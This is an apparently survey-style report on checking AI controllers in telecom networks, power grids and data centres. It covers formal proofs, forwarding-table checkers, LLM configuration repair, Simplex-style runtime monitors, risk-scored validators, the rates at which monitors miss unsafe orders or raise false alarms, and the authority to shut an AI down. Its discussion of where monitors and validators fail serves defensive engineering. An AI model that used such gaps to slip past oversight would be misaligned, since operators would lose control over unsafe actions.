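In *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021) used Marabou to examine three controllers trained by trial and error. Aurora decides how fast a computer should send data over the internet (congestion control). Pensieve chooses the resolution for the next few seconds of a video. DeepRM assigns jobs to a computing cluster's processors and memory. The table combines their results with those of an earlier version of their tool, whiRL.

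| Controller | Property | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | In excellent conditions, it never lowers the sending rate | Refuted |
| Aurora | If excellent conditions persist, it eventually raises the rate | Proved in seconds |
| Aurora | If poor conditions persist, it eventually lowers the rate | Proved in about 4.5 hours |
| Pensieve | In excellent conditions, it raises the resolution before the download ends | Refuted |
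| Pensieve | In poor conditions, it lowers the resolution before the download ends | Proved in about 20 minutes, under some assumptions |
| DeepRM | When no resources are free, it waits | Refuted |

To prove that a controller eventually takes a desired action, the solver searches for a run of *k* consecutive steps, starting from any situation, in which the action never occurs. If no such run exists, the controller must take the action within *k* steps. For Aurora in excellent conditions, *k* = 2 was enough, so Aurora may wrongly slow down for one step, but it can't go two consecutive steps without speeding up.

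The proof showed that whenever DeepRM's queue held identical jobs, it preferred starting the second job to waiting, however busy the cluster was. A few failed tests might have made this general flaw look like isolated mistakes.

The formulas that were proved are narrower than the property names suggest. For Aurora, "poor conditions" means that the sender has been transmitting at least twice as fast as data arrived, while delays stayed close to their minimum. A link that loses a third of its packets or has long queues falls outside this definition. For Pensieve, the formula requires only that the highest resolution isn't the top choice, and it covers download times in steps of 0.1 seconds.

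*Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking* (Zangooei, Weil and colleagues, 2026) uses several solvers to compare a controller's decisions on two slightly different inputs. Metamorphic testing does the same for selected pairs of inputs, but a solver can cover every pair in a range. One of the controllers, CMARS, divides radio capacity among the slices of a mobile network. In a nearly idle network, changing its inputs by no more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, raised one slice's allocation from 3 units to 29. Ordinary measurement noise could cause such a jump, and random tests would probably miss it.

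Smaller models were easier to verify. Zangooei and colleagues trained two versions of Pensieve, with about 103,000 and 27,000 parameters, which performed almost equally well in training. With a limit of ten minutes per question, the solvers left about 45% fewer questions unanswered for the smaller version. An operator that wants proofs should therefore ask its supplier for the smallest model that performs well enough. Language models, which have billions of parameters, are far larger than any model in these studies. A proof may also not hold after retraining, because some properties that held at one stage of Pensieve's training failed at a later one.

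A supplier could make a proof sound broader than it is by quoting how much of each input's range it covers. When Zangooei and colleagues limited each of Aurora's nine inputs to 70% of its range, all three solvers proved all three properties. Those limits cover only about 4% of the possible input combinations (0.7^9). Over the full range, one solver found violations of every property and the other two ran out of time.

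### Bounding the worst case in a power grid

When small violations of a property are tolerable but large ones are dangerous, knowing only whether a violation is possible is of limited use. Engineers can ask how large a violation could become.

Grid operators regularly calculate how much each power station should generate to meet demand at the lowest cost without overloading lines or pushing voltages outside their limits. This calculation, called optimal power flow, is slow, but a neural network can learn to approximate it from solved examples. Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, trained such networks for model grids with 57 to 793 buses (points where lines, generators and consumers connect). Some were thousands of times faster than the conventional calculation.

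Giraud and colleagues used a solver to check whether a voltage could exceed its limit by more than a given amount, for any demand between 60% and 100% of the nominal level. If the solver proved that it couldn't, they tried a smaller amount. If the solver found a counterexample or ran out of time, they tried a larger one. The result is an upper bound on the violation, and the true worst case may be well below it. *Learning Optimal Power Flow* (2020) obtained guarantees for a simpler version of the problem that are exact if the solver has time to finish.

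Giraud and colleagues also used a fast version of the bounds during training, so that the networks learned to keep them small. For the largest grid, this lowered the upper bound on voltage violations from 53 times the base voltage to 0.35 times. No real grid would reach 53 times its normal voltage, so the first figure mainly shows that the solver couldn't bound the original network tightly. In 5,000 test cases, the largest violation rose from 0.01 to 0.05. The new training clearly made the network easier to verify, but the evidence that it made the network safer is weaker. Giraud and colleagues say that even 0.35 may need to come down before widespread use.

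The results were better for the smallest grid. They prove that, at the voltages the neural network predicts, no line exceeds its limit for any demand in the covered range.

That qualification matters because the predicted voltages don't exactly match the real demand. In the largest grid, the match for active power (the part that does useful work) averaged only about 85% at individual consumers. The real grid has to serve the real demand, so its voltages would differ from those in the proof. Giraud and colleagues tested another design, in which the neural network sets the generators and a conventional calculation finds the remaining values. This design matches demand exactly, but their solver can't bound the line loads it produces. Neither design's proof covers how quickly power stations can change their output, so a station might not be able to reach a proved setting in time.

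### Checking the configuration the AI proposes

A language-model agent that writes router commands is too large for these solvers, but the forwarding tables its commands produce are much simpler to examine. Each router's table lists the next router for each range of destination addresses. A program can work out where these tables will send packets without knowing who or what wrote them.

One way to do this is header space analysis. *WedgeTail* (2017) explains that the method treats a packet's header, which contains its addresses and other details, as a point in a space with one dimension per bit. It treats each router as a function that turns one set of headers into another. To find out which packets can travel from one port to another, the checker starts with the set of all possible headers at the first port, as in *Consistent SDNs through Network State Fuzzing* (2019). It then follows the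 set from router to router.

In an example network of four routers, A, B, C and D, staff offices and a public Wi-Fi network connect to A, and the servers of a control centre connect to D. Staff may reach the servers, but Wi-Fi users may not. The main link to D comes from B and has a filter that drops packets from Wi-Fi addresses. C has a slow, unfiltered backup link to D, so it normally sends its own traffic through A and B. To save electricity, an AI agent proposes switching off the main link at night.

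| | A sends to | B sends to | C sends to | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current routes | B | D | A | Staff reach the servers, and the filter stops Wi-Fi users |
| First proposal | B | C | A | Packets circle between A, B and C |
| Second proposal | B | C | D | Staff reach the servers, and so do Wi-Fi users |

The checker starts at A with the set of all headers addressed to the servers. Under the first proposal, the set passes from A to B and from B to C, then returns to A unchanged. This is a loop, so real packets would circle until the routers discarded them. Under the second proposal, the set reaches D but still includes headers with Wi-Fi source addresses. The checker compares it with the set of forbidden headers, finds an overlap, and can print a header from the overlap as an example.

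If the Wi-Fi network and the control centre each have 65,536 addresses, about 4.3 billion pairs of addresses are forbidden. Every router treats these pairs alike, so the checker can handle them all in one step. By contrast, a tester who sent packets only from the offices would see no failures in the second proposal.

Large networks have many more rules, but the rules overlap heavily. Stanford University's network had 71 access lists with 1,584 rules, which one method reduced to 21 basic conditions, according to *Applying Formal Methods to Networking* (2013). But if rules can match arbitrary patterns of bits, even finding loops can take impractically long. *Forwarding Tables Verification through Representative Header Sets* (2016) shows that the number of groups of headers to check stays manageable when rules use ordinary address prefixes and number ranges, as they do in practice.

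The verification tool VeriFlow saves time by rechecking only the packets that a new forwarding rule affects. Batfish, another such tool, reads configuration files and works out the forwarding tables that routers would build from them, so engineers can check a change before any router receives it. Operators can also have such a tool automatically block changes that fail its checks before they reach the live network.

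### Language models paired with a checker

A checker can also help a language model correct its own mistakes. In *What do LLMs need to Synthesize Correct Router Configurations?*, Mondal, Tang and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 alone made serious errors in syntax, network layout and meaning. When they sent it error messages from checkers, it eventually produced verified configurations. People still had to write some of the prompts, but only one for every ten automatic ones when GPT-4 translated a Cisco configuration into Juniper's format, and one for every six when it wrote a routing policy for several routers.

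How much this feedback helps depends on what the checker examines. *An LLM-based Agentic Framework for Accessible Network Control* (2025) used GPT-4o to configure a network with a layout common in data centres, and tested the output with a checker for YANG, a standard language for describing network settings. The syntax was correct in 33% of the first outputs. With the checker's feedback, GPT-4o repaired 87.5% of the errors within five rounds, which would bring the share with correct syntax to about 92%.

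Yet with only the syntax checker to help, the system produced no correct configurations. A syntax checker can't detect a wrong address, a missing device or a missing rule that should block traffic. Accuracy rose to 46% when the system could also look up the relevant parts of the existing configuration, and to 77% when it first described those parts in plain language. The sample was probably small, since the exact percentages correspond to 6 and 10 successes out of 13.

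*GraphCue for SDN Configuration Code Synthesis* (2025) uses a stronger checker, which builds the network in software and applies the proposed configuration. It then reports whether neighbouring routers have connected and whether packets can travel between selected endpoints. But somebody has to select the endpoints, and the second proposal for the four-router network would pass if that person included the path from the offices to the servers but not the path from the Wi-Fi network.

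Newer models need less correction on small tasks. *An Experimental Study on the Functional Correctness of Network Device Configurations* (2026) compared the routing tables that routers produced from chatbots' first answers with a table from a manual configuration. ChatGPT's configurations worked fully, Gemini's almost did, and LeChat's left the routing tables incomplete. The comparison required a known correct result, which an operator planning a new change usually lacks.

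There is less evidence for large networks. Operators keep their configurations confidential, so *Benchmarking LLM-Driven Network Configuration Repair* (2026) generates artificial networks and inserts faults for models to repair. It describes the correct and safe repair of realistic, large-scale configurations as underexplored. *NetConfArena* (2026) warns that a router may accept a command that doesn't produce the intended behaviour, so an agent that treats acceptance as success can stop too early.

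### Proving the wrong property

A checker can compare a configuration only with the requirements it receives, and those requirements are hard to write. *LLM-based Config Synthesis requires Disambiguation* (Mondal, Bjorner and colleagues, 2025) studies the ordered lists of rules that routers use to filter traffic and select routes, where the first matching rule applies. A new "allow" rule may therefore have no effect if placed below a broader "deny" rule, but may override it if placed above. Batfish can prove that the new rule is correct on its own, but the request for it may not specify where it belongs in the list.

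This ambiguity is common. Mondal and colleagues found that 37.7% of the 11,088 access lists in a university network contained rules that conflict for some packets. The share was still about 18.6% when they excluded cases where one rule is simply an exception to a broader one. Among 237 access lists from a large cloud provider, 48 had more than 20 overlaps.

The proposed remedy is a program that finds an example on which two possible positions for a new rule lead to different results, then asks the engineer which result is right. Each answer eliminates half the remaining positions, so about seven questions are enough for 100 overlapping rules. The prototype could choose only between the top and the bottom of a list. In a test with three routers, GPT-4 wrote every new rule correctly at the first attempt, but the program still had to ask 17 questions. These would have been necessary even with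 a better language model, because the requests didn't contain the answers.

If the rApp's only inputs are load measurements, engineers can't even state the coverage rule that was missing in the emergency-cell case as a property of its neural network, because the solver deals only with the neural network's inputs and outputs.

For this rule, checking the result works better. A program could take the list of cells that would stay on and check that they still cover every place on the coverage map. This check needs no access to the rApp, and it would have stopped the order. As with simulator tests, though, an error in the map could let an unsafe shutdown pass.

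### What lies outside the model

Proving the right property doesn't help if the model of the environment is wrong. The proof for Pensieve, for example, assumes that each four-second piece of video takes between 4 and 15 seconds to download, so it no longer applies if a download takes 40 seconds. Giraud and colleagues calculate currents from a fixed description of each grid's lines. If a storm takes a line out of service, the operator needs a new proof for the changed grid and has little time to produce it.

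Proofs about forwarding usually leave out load. Suppose the agent in the four-router example adds the missing filter to the backup link. Its plan now has no loop and no forbidden path, so it passes. But if the backup link can carry 1 gigabit per second and the night-time traffic is 4 gigabits per second, about three quarters of the data won't get through. The proof is still correct, because it only establishes that a path exists and doesn't cover the path's capacity.

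Timing can cause a temporary loop even when the final configuration is safe. If B starts sending packets to C before C has switched to its link with D, C will send them back to A. This creates the same loop as in the first proposal, and it lasts until C switches. Checking the routes only before and after the change would miss it. Some checkers follow a network in real time, but *VERCEL* (2024) describes how hard it is to handle bursts of updates and messages that arrive too late.

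Some equipment also behaves in ways the model can't represent. According to *Initial Service Provider DevOps concept, capabilities and proposed tools* (2015), header space analysis could not yet handle devices whose rules depend on earlier traffic, such as a firewall that admits a reply only after someone inside the network has sent a request. If the request leaves by one route and the reply returns by another, the firewall on the return route may block the reply even though the forwarding tables are correct.

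A change can also affect something unrelated to forwarding. Suppose the mobile base stations behind D receive their clock signal over the main link from B. When the agent switches that link off, every packet may still have a permitted route, but the base stations gradually lose synchronisation and begin to interfere with one another.

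## Checking each decision before it takes effect

Runtime assurance means checking a controller's decisions during operation and blocking or replacing those that break a rule. Because the check runs in the live network, it can use the network's current state, including a closed mast or failed line that a model can leave out. In the emergency-cell case, the check would come after the rApp orders the cell off and before the cell receives the order.

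Such a check examines only the order, not how the controller arrived at it, so it works equally well for a neural network, a language model or a ten-line script. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) points out that engineers therefore don't have to verify the check again when someone retrains or replaces the controller. The paper also cautions that operators still need some confidence in the controller itself. A controller is of little use if half of its orders fail the check, even though the network may be safe.

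### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design for runtime assurance is the Simplex architecture. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers originally proposed it for trying out new, complex controllers on safety-critical systems. It has four parts:

1. The AI controller proposes an action.
2. A monitor measures the state of the system and reads the proposal.
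3. A switching rule determines whether the AI controller may stay in charge.
4. If not, a fallback controller takes over. This is a simpler controller that engineers already trust.

The fallback controller can be much worse at the job than the AI controller. In a mobile network, it might wake every cell, which wastes electricity but restores the network's full coverage. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, describe this arrangement as separating capability from authority. The AI controller provides the performance, but its commands reach the equipment only while the monitor detects that the conditions for safe operation are met.

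Simplex works only if the fallback controller can keep the system safe from the state in which it takes over. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls such states recoverable. If the fallback starts in one of them, the system stays in recoverable states from then on. A system can be in an unrecoverable state before it has broken any rule. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit anything yet, but no braking system can stop it in time.

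Suppose the air in a server hall must not exceed 27 °C. The AI controller has turned down the cooling too far, and the temperature is rising by 0.5 °C a minute. The fallback controller runs every chiller at full power, but the chillers take six minutes to have any effect, during which the hall warms by 3 °C. The fallback therefore has to take over by 24 °C. If the monitor waits until 26 °C, the hall will reach 29 °C. If the monitor takes only one reading a minute, the threshold has to be 23.5 °C, because the hall could warm by half a degree between readings.

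The threshold is only as reliable as the figures used to set it. If the hall warms by 1 °C a minute on a hot day, a handover at 23.5 °C comes too late. Zheng and colleagues stress that a threshold estimated from tests is evidence, not a guarantee, however careful the tests.

A better fallback controller lets the AI operate over a wider range of conditions. If the chillers took effect within two minutes, the AI could let the hall reach 25.5 °C before the fallback took over. In Simplex, the AI can use only the states from which engineers have certified that the fallback works, which Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) describe as its main limit in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*. Their design for mobile robots switches between several fallback controllers to enlarge that set of states.

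The emergency cell has no such margin, because anyone in the valley who needs an ambulance loses service as soon as the cell is off. The fallback can turn the cell back on, but it can't undo a failed call. If emergency coverage must never lapse, the monitor has to block the order to switch the cell off. Turning the cell back on might be enough if a gap of 30 seconds is acceptable, provided that the trigger doesn't depend on phones in the valley, which have no service.

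Blocking a proposed action isn't always safe. If a monitor rejects a grid controller's proposal to move load off a line that is about to overload, the line will overload unless something else relieves it. The grid therefore needs a fallback that can do so, such as an older rule-based scheme or an engineer with enough time to intervene.

According to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019), the fallback controller in the traditional design stays in charge forever after a takeover, and there had been relatively little work on handing control back. In a mobile network, one rejected order would then leave every cell on indefinitely. But if the AI returns as soon as the readings look normal, the two controllers may keep alternating. In the server hall, the operator could prevent this by letting the AI return only below a second threshold of, say, 21 °C.

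### Bounds, shields, validators and people

Operators can check each of the controller's orders, which is less drastic than replacing the whole controller over one bad order. There are four common ways to do this.

| Check | Basis for the verdict | The emergency cell stays on if |
|---|---|---|
| Bounds check | Limits written in advance, such as a range for transmitter power | someone wrote a limit for coverage in this area |
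| Shield | Rules that separate safe actions from unsafe ones | the rules include coverage |
| Independent validator | A separate model, rule engine or database | its data show that no other cell reaches the valley |
| Human approval | An engineer's knowledge | the engineer knows the valley and reads the order carefully |

Unlike a bounds check, which can only accept or reject a value, a shield can also change the AI's order, for example by reducing a power cut from 10 decibels to 3, while leaving the AI in control. Zheng and colleagues suggest combining shields with Simplex, so that the shield corrects individual orders and the fallback takes over when the assumptions behind the AI's operation no longer hold. However, Jäger and colleagues note that safety filters, which are shields that calculate a correction while the system runs, can cause chattering (rapid switching back and forth).

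An independent validator is most useful if it uses information that the AI controller lacks. A second model trained on the same load measurements would probably also classify the emergency cell as idle. A validator that checks a plain database of sole-coverage cells would reject the decision, without using AI.

The network can change between the check and the action. Suppose an order to switch off a cell passes its check at 22:58, the neighbouring mast fails at 22:59, and the cell switches off at 23:00. *Execution-Finality for AI-Native 5G/6G and O-RAN* (Das, 2026) proposes two separate checks for this problem. One system validates the order and issues an authorisation for that order alone. Immediately before the change, a second system next to the equipment verifies that the authorisation is still valid. If either check fails, the order must be blocked, as a warning is not enough. In this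 example, the second check would stop the shutdown only if the authorisation depends on the neighbouring mast being in service.

Das's text is an Internet-Draft, a working document that individuals can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. It is not a standard. In Das's scheme, human approval isn't enough by itself, because an engineer may approve an order that is out of date by the time the equipment executes it.

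### Scoring how much checking a decision needs

An operator that sent every order to several validators would slow the network down for no good reason. Sharma, whose emergency cell has served as the example throughout, proposed in July 2026 to match the check to the risk. The proposal, Guard Rail Validation, rates each order on six dimensions and adds up the weighted points:

*S* = Σ *w* × *d*

Here *d* is the number of points on a dimension and *w* is its weight. With the default weights, the maximum is 21.

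| Dimension | Points (*d*) | Weight (*w*) | Emergency cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | 1 (one element) to 4 (whole network) | 1 | 1 |
| Type of action | 0 (read) to 4 (shut down) | 1 | 3, for "deactivate" |
| Service affected | 1 (simple connected devices) to 4 (emergency) | 1.5 | 4 × 1.5 = 6 |
| Autonomy of the agent | 0 (advisory) to 2 (autonomous) | 1 | 2 |
| Reversibility | 0 (immediate) to 2 (irreversible) | 1 | 0 or 1 |
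| Recent pattern | 0 (normal) to 2 (contradictory orders, or a burst from many agents) | 1.5 | 0 |
| Total | | | 12 or 13 |

The total determines the check:

- Low (0 to 4): the network executes the order and logs it.
- Medium (5 to 8): a bounds check has to pass.
- High (9 to 12): one independent validator has to agree.
- Critical (13 or more): by default, two of three validators have to agree, and for emergency services all of them.

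Switching off the emergency cell scores 12 if the operator considers the action immediately reversible and 13 if it considers the reversal delayed. Sharma's walkthrough assumes a delay, so the order scores 13 and just reaches the critical level. One of the three validators agrees to the order because the cell has no load. Another objects because no other cell provides emergency coverage there, and the third objects because the order would violate a minimum-coverage agreement. The network blocks the order and notifies the operator.

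An operator could easily have chosen the other rating. Abdelaziz, for example, regards any loss of performance from energy saving as almost instantly reversible. With that rating, the order would score 12 and need approval from only one validator. If that were the validator that checks load, it would approve the order, and the valley would lose its coverage. Sharma acknowledges that small changes in the weights can move a decision to another level, and recommends running the system in a logging-only mode before letting it block anything.

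The default values cause two further problems. First, in a network without slices, the service affected counts as ordinary mobile broadband, worth 2 points, so the emergency cell scores 9 or 10, like any other cell. Second, with that score, every shutdown of an ordinary broadband cell by an autonomous agent needs an independent validator. Sharma expects routine energy-saving actions to proceed unimpeded, but operators would have to change the thresholds to allow this, which they are free to do.

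Missing safeguards don't necessarily stop an order. If nobody has defined a bound for a parameter, the bounds check counts as a pass, with a note in the log. The proposal is inconsistent about missing validators. One passage requires the system to escalate high and critical decisions to the operator, while another lets a high-level decision drop to a bounds check if no sufficiently different validator is available. Under the second rule, an order goes through if the operator has neither a validator nor a bound for it. Smith and Palin (2026), in *Governance Framework for AI-Mediated Autonomous Network Device Management*, another individual Internet-Draft, instead recommend that the system block an action by default if it can't complete a check.

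Faster controllers get less protection. For xApps, Sharma proposes only a bounds check against locally stored rules, because there is no time to consult outside validators. An order that exceeds its bounds or is not on the list of approved actions goes to the slower system for a full check. Sharma describes the lighter check as a deliberate trade-off, claims no formal safety guarantee for any part of the framework, and has not yet tested it on a network.

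### What prototypes have measured

Three research prototypes do come with measurements, all of them from simulated or emulated networks.

*VeriRAN* (Basaran and Dressler, 2026) tests a shield for dividing a base station's capacity among three slices. Two software agents propose a division every second. The shield enforces a minimum share for each slice and limits how much a share can change from one second to the next. The minimum for the slice carrying urgent, low-latency traffic is normally 25%, rising to 40% when the network is under stress. If the measurements are out of date or far outside the usual range, the shield ignores the proposal and uses a weighted average of the previous division (45%) and a preset safe one (55%). The preset division gives the urgent slice 55% of the capacity.

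This fallback satisfies the Simplex condition for the urgent slice. Even if that slice had only 25% a second earlier, the fallback raises it to 0.45 × 25% + 0.55 × 55%, or about 41.5%, which is above the stricter minimum.

With the shield, the urgent slice's service violations fell from 1.66% to 0.40%, while total throughput fell by about 2%. The paper's text describes violations as eliminated, which its results table doesn't support. If the 0.40% refers to one-second periods, violations would total nearly six minutes a day under similar conditions. The wording is ambiguous, but the shield seems to have trimmed about 43% of the agents' proposals and blocked about 8%, so the results reflect the shield's fixed rules as much as the agents. The 2.2-millisecond delay that Basaran and Dressler report is the 95th-percentile delay for the urgent slice's data, not the time the check takes.

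In *Graph-Symbolic Policy Enforcement and Control (G-SPEC)*, Vijay and Ethiraj (2025) checked a language model that repairs faults in the core of a 5G network, where traffic from the base stations comes together. Their program keeps a map of the network's components and connections. It applies the model's plan to a copy of this map, one step at a time, and tests the result of each step against 88 rules. If any step breaks a rule or refers to a component that doesn't exist, the program rejects the whole plan. In one case, the model's plan would have moved traffic to a base station that the operator had already taken out of service.

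In 500 artificial fault scenarios on a simulated network of 450 components, the check let through no plan that broke a rule. Without the check, GPT-4 broke rules in 8.2% of cases, or 2.1% after additional training. The check took 142 milliseconds on average, and 314 milliseconds on artificial networks with 100,000 components. Vijay and Ethiraj consider these delays acceptable for decisions that take several seconds, but too long for fast radio control.

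The design largely guarantees the result of zero violations, because the program rejects every plan that breaks one of its 88 rules and the test counts violations of the same rules. Vijay and Ethiraj acknowledge that problems outside the rules remain a risk, and the emergency cell shows how one can arise. One rule forbids cutting a slice's total capacity by more than 20%. If the emergency slice runs on 500 similar cells, switching off the only one in the valley would cut the slice's capacity by just 0.2%, so this rule would allow it.

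The map can also be out of date. The program does not act on data more than 15 seconds old, but a mast that failed five seconds ago may still appear on the map as working. The program could then approve switching off the neighbouring cell. Vijay and Ethiraj call the delay before a failure shows on the map the "blind interval" and leave it to lower-level safety mechanisms.

For faster decisions, *On AI Verification in Open RAN* (Soundrarajan, Fiandrino and colleagues, 2025) proposes a decision tree, a simple model that reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. It checks an xApp that divides capacity among slices every 250 milliseconds. The tree predicts which slice a user belongs to from measurements such as the user's data speed. A wrong prediction suggests that the xApp no longer treats that slice as it did in training.

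Soundrarajan and colleagues tested the tree on 10,000 samples for each of two versions of the xApp. The data came from an emulated city network, and for one version they added samples from a generative model. The tree guessed correctly in 82% of cases for the version that maximises data speed and 91% for the version that minimises delay.

This could help engineers notice gradual changes, but it is too imprecise for blocking decisions. If the operator blocked a decision after every wrong guess, nearly one in five normal samples would trigger a block for the first version. The test also doesn't show how many harmful decisions the tree would catch. Soundrarajan and colleagues say the tree checks consistency and gives no formal guarantee. They argue it is fast enough to run alongside the xApp, but don't report a measured time.

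### The arithmetic of false alarms

Even a far more accurate monitor would produce mostly false alarms, because unsafe decisions are rare. Suppose a network makes 1,000,000 decisions a day, of which 10 are unsafe. A monitor catches 95% of the unsafe decisions and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the safe ones. On an average day:

- It blocks 9.5 unsafe decisions and misses 0.5, or one every two days.
- It also blocks about 1,000 safe decisions.

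Only about one blocked decision in 106 is therefore unsafe. An operator who looked only at the two percentages would probably expect much better.

The harm from the 1,000 false alarms depends on what they block. Wrongly stopping a cell from going to sleep wastes some electricity, while wrongly stopping a repair prolongs an outage. It therefore makes sense to use a strict monitor for shutdowns and a more lenient one for repairs, even when both concern the same cell.

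A second monitor can reduce either kind of error, but not both at once. Suppose it is as accurate as the first and makes its mistakes independently:

| Rule | Safe decisions blocked per day | Unsafe decisions missed |
|---|---|---|
| One monitor | about 1,000 | one every two days |
| Two monitors, either can block | about 2,000 | one every 40 days |
| Two monitors, both must object to block | about 1 | about one a day |

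Under Sharma's unanimity rule for emergency services, any single objection blocks the order, as in the middle row of the comparison. This is sensible for an action that could cause deaths, but it would be a nuisance for ordinary traffic.

In practice, the monitors' mistakes won't be fully independent. Sharma requires validators to differ in model design, training data or method, but two quite different validators can still use the same coverage map. If the map wrongly shows a signal in the valley, both will approve the shutdown. In that case, checking the map would help the operator more than buying a third validator.

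### How well people supervise

An operator might send all blocked decisions to engineers for review. At two minutes each, the roughly 1,010 decisions a day would take nearly 34 hours, or more than four full shifts. The engineers would see about 105 harmless decisions for every unsafe one, and might well start releasing them without much thought.

Having engineers review the blocked decisions would make the network less safe than leaving them all blocked, because the engineers would release some unsafe ones by mistake. If they recognised 80% of the 9.5 unsafe decisions that reached them each day, they would release about 1.9. Adding the 0.5 that the monitor misses gives 2.4 unsafe decisions a day, almost five times as many as with the monitor alone. Review would also restore the 1,000 safe decisions that had been blocked. It is worthwhile if those decisions are valuable, as repairs are, but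 for routine energy saving it would be cheaper and safer to leave the cells on.

The 80% is an assumption. Published measurements of how well engineers supervise AI controllers in real networks seem to be scarce, and standards proposals mostly rely on assertion. An IETF (2026) draft on language models in network management calls full automation impractical because models invent facts, make operational errors and leave nobody accountable. It proposes keeping a person in the loop. Wu, Ceccarelli and colleagues (2026), in *Problem Statement for Observability, Intervention and Control (I&C) in Multi-Agent Autonomous Networks*, argue that always relying on people is usually impractical too, because of the volume and speed of the data. Both could be right, because the drafts cite different weaknesses.

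Hobbs and colleagues describe a single case from aviation, in which a student pilot lost consciousness in an F-16 over Arizona in May 2016. The aircraft dropped from more than 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. His instructor, watching from another aircraft, told him three times over the radio to recover. Around the third call, an automatic system levelled the wings and pulled the aircraft up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

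The instructor was attentive, qualified and correct, but he had only a radio and could not step in directly. An engineer supervising a controller needs a direct way to stop it and enough time to do so. There is often enough time when the controller reroutes power, but never when it schedules radio transmissions.

Smith and Palin would slow the AI down to a pace that people can follow. Their draft concerns language-model agents that repair routers and similar devices. By default, an agent may take five corrective actions an hour, and operators should never allow more than 20. Low-risk and medium-risk actions can proceed automatically, while high-risk ones wait for a person's approval. If the agent can't reach anyone through any channel, it may only monitor. These limits are reasonable for repairs, which should be infrequent anyway. They would defeat the purpose of a central energy-saving rApp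 that switches thousands of cells every night. (The AI Act's article on human oversight doesn't prescribe a pace.)

### Google's data-centre cooling

Google combined several of these checks in an early and large deployment. It had used AI since 2016 to recommend settings for cooling its data centres, and staff chose which recommendations to follow. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018), the recommendations cut cooling energy by around 40%. In August 2018, *Safety-first AI for autonomous data center cooling and industrial control* (Gasparik, Gamble and Gao) announced that the AI was now controlling the cooling itself at several data centres.

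Google DeepMind (2018) refers to eight safety mechanisms. The AI estimates its confidence in each action and discards those it has low confidence in. A program then checks the best remaining actions against safety constraints that the data-centre operators wrote. The local control system checks the instructions again when they arrive from the cloud. DataCentreNews UK adds that operators can leave AI control at any time and that Google deliberately limited the system.

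The local check is the most reassuring of these measures because it doesn't depend on the AI or its cloud software working correctly. The confidence estimate offers less protection because an AI can be confident and wrong, and an rApp would be very confident that the emergency cell has no traffic.

The 40% savings date from the period when people still approved the changes, so they can't be credited to autonomous control. Google appears not to have published how often the local systems have since rejected an instruction, or how often staff have taken back control. The deployment shows that a company was willing to rely on such checks, but without those numbers it doesn't show how much the checks contributed to safety.

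### Who may switch the AI off

Smith and Palin say that people must always be able to withdraw the agent's authority without giving a reason, and that the withdrawal must take effect at once, without the agent asking for confirmation. They also distinguish a full stop from a pause, in which the agent keeps monitoring and raising alarms but takes no corrective action.

Stopping a controller doesn't necessarily make the network safe. If an engineer stops the energy-saving rApp at midnight, the cells it has switched off stay off, and nothing is left to switch them back on. The engineer needs a command that stops the rApp and returns the network to a safe configuration. Wu and colleagues, who work for Huawei, Cisco and two mobile operators, report that no standard protocol exists for suspending an agent immediately or returning to the last safe state. According to Sharma, telecom standards let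 operators deactivate a model's entire decision function, but not block a single unsafe decision.

The drafts also leave open who should have the authority to stop the controller in a network with several companies. The night-shift engineer may see the problem first but not know what else depends on the controller. The supplier may know that its latest model is faulty but isn't responsible for the operator's service. Letting either of them stop the controller protects against a faulty AI but exposes the network to a mistaken or malicious stop.

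An unconditional right to switch off an AI has a drawback even within one company. Suppose an AI controller runs a power grid closer to its limits than the older controller could manage. If an engineer switches the AI off during the evening peak, the older controller takes over a grid in a state it can't handle, and the switch-off causes an overload. People can safely turn the AI off at any moment only if it always keeps the grid in states from which the older controller can recover. The operator therefore gives up some of the AI's performance even on days when nobody switches it off.

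There also needs to be a rule for when the AI may act again. Under Smith and Palin's draft, an agent that has handed a problem to a person may retry the same repair only if someone explicitly permits it or the problem disappears and later returns. The second condition could be risky with an intermittent fault. A loose cable that fails every hour would count as a new problem each time, and the agent could repeat the same failed repair until it reached the draft's limit of three actions a day on the same component.

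## Verifying several controllers and operators together

The checks in the previous section mostly examine one order at a time. Two orders can each pass such a check and still do harm together, for example if one controller switches off one of a village's two cells and another controller switches off the other. The risk is greater when the controllers belong to different companies, because neither company sees the other's orders.

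NICT's example of this is an edge node, a small computing centre close to the users. NICT gives no figures, so suppose the node is running at 50% of its capacity and may not exceed 90%. A mobile operator's AI predicts a surge of traffic and proposes work that needs another 30%. At the same moment, a cloud company's AI proposes moving in work that also needs 30%, because the company's main data centre is short of power. Each company checks only its own proposal against the current load, calculates a total of 80%, and goes ahead, so the node is given work that needs 110% of its capacity.

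If the companies had to reserve capacity before acting, the first reservation would raise the recorded load to 80% and the next request would fail. This check doesn't require knowing how either AI works, but both companies have to use the same register, and someone has to run it.

The overload can also slow the mobile operator's reaction to it. NICT points out that the operator's network-control software may run on the same server as other customers' AI services and compete with them for processors. Control orders then arrive late just as the surge begins. The operator can set processors aside for control, but a reserve large enough to prevent the delay wastes money. Buying a bigger node may not help either, since the cloud company's AI might fill it.

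### Direct, indirect and implicit conflicts

Controllers can also conflict within one company's network. The O-RAN Alliance distinguishes three kinds of conflict between control applications. *PACIFISTA* (Brach del Prever, D'Oro and colleagues, 2024) defines them by what the applications control and what the operator can observe.

| Conflict | What happens | Example | How to find it |
|---|---|---|---|
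| Direct | Two applications control the same setting | One xApp lowers a cell's transmitter power to save energy while another raises it to improve coverage | Compare the lists of settings that the applications control |
| Indirect | They control different settings that affect each other or the same measurement, through a link the operator can observe | An rApp reduces a cell's bandwidth to save energy while an xApp requests more capacity for video | Keep a map of which settings affect which measurements |
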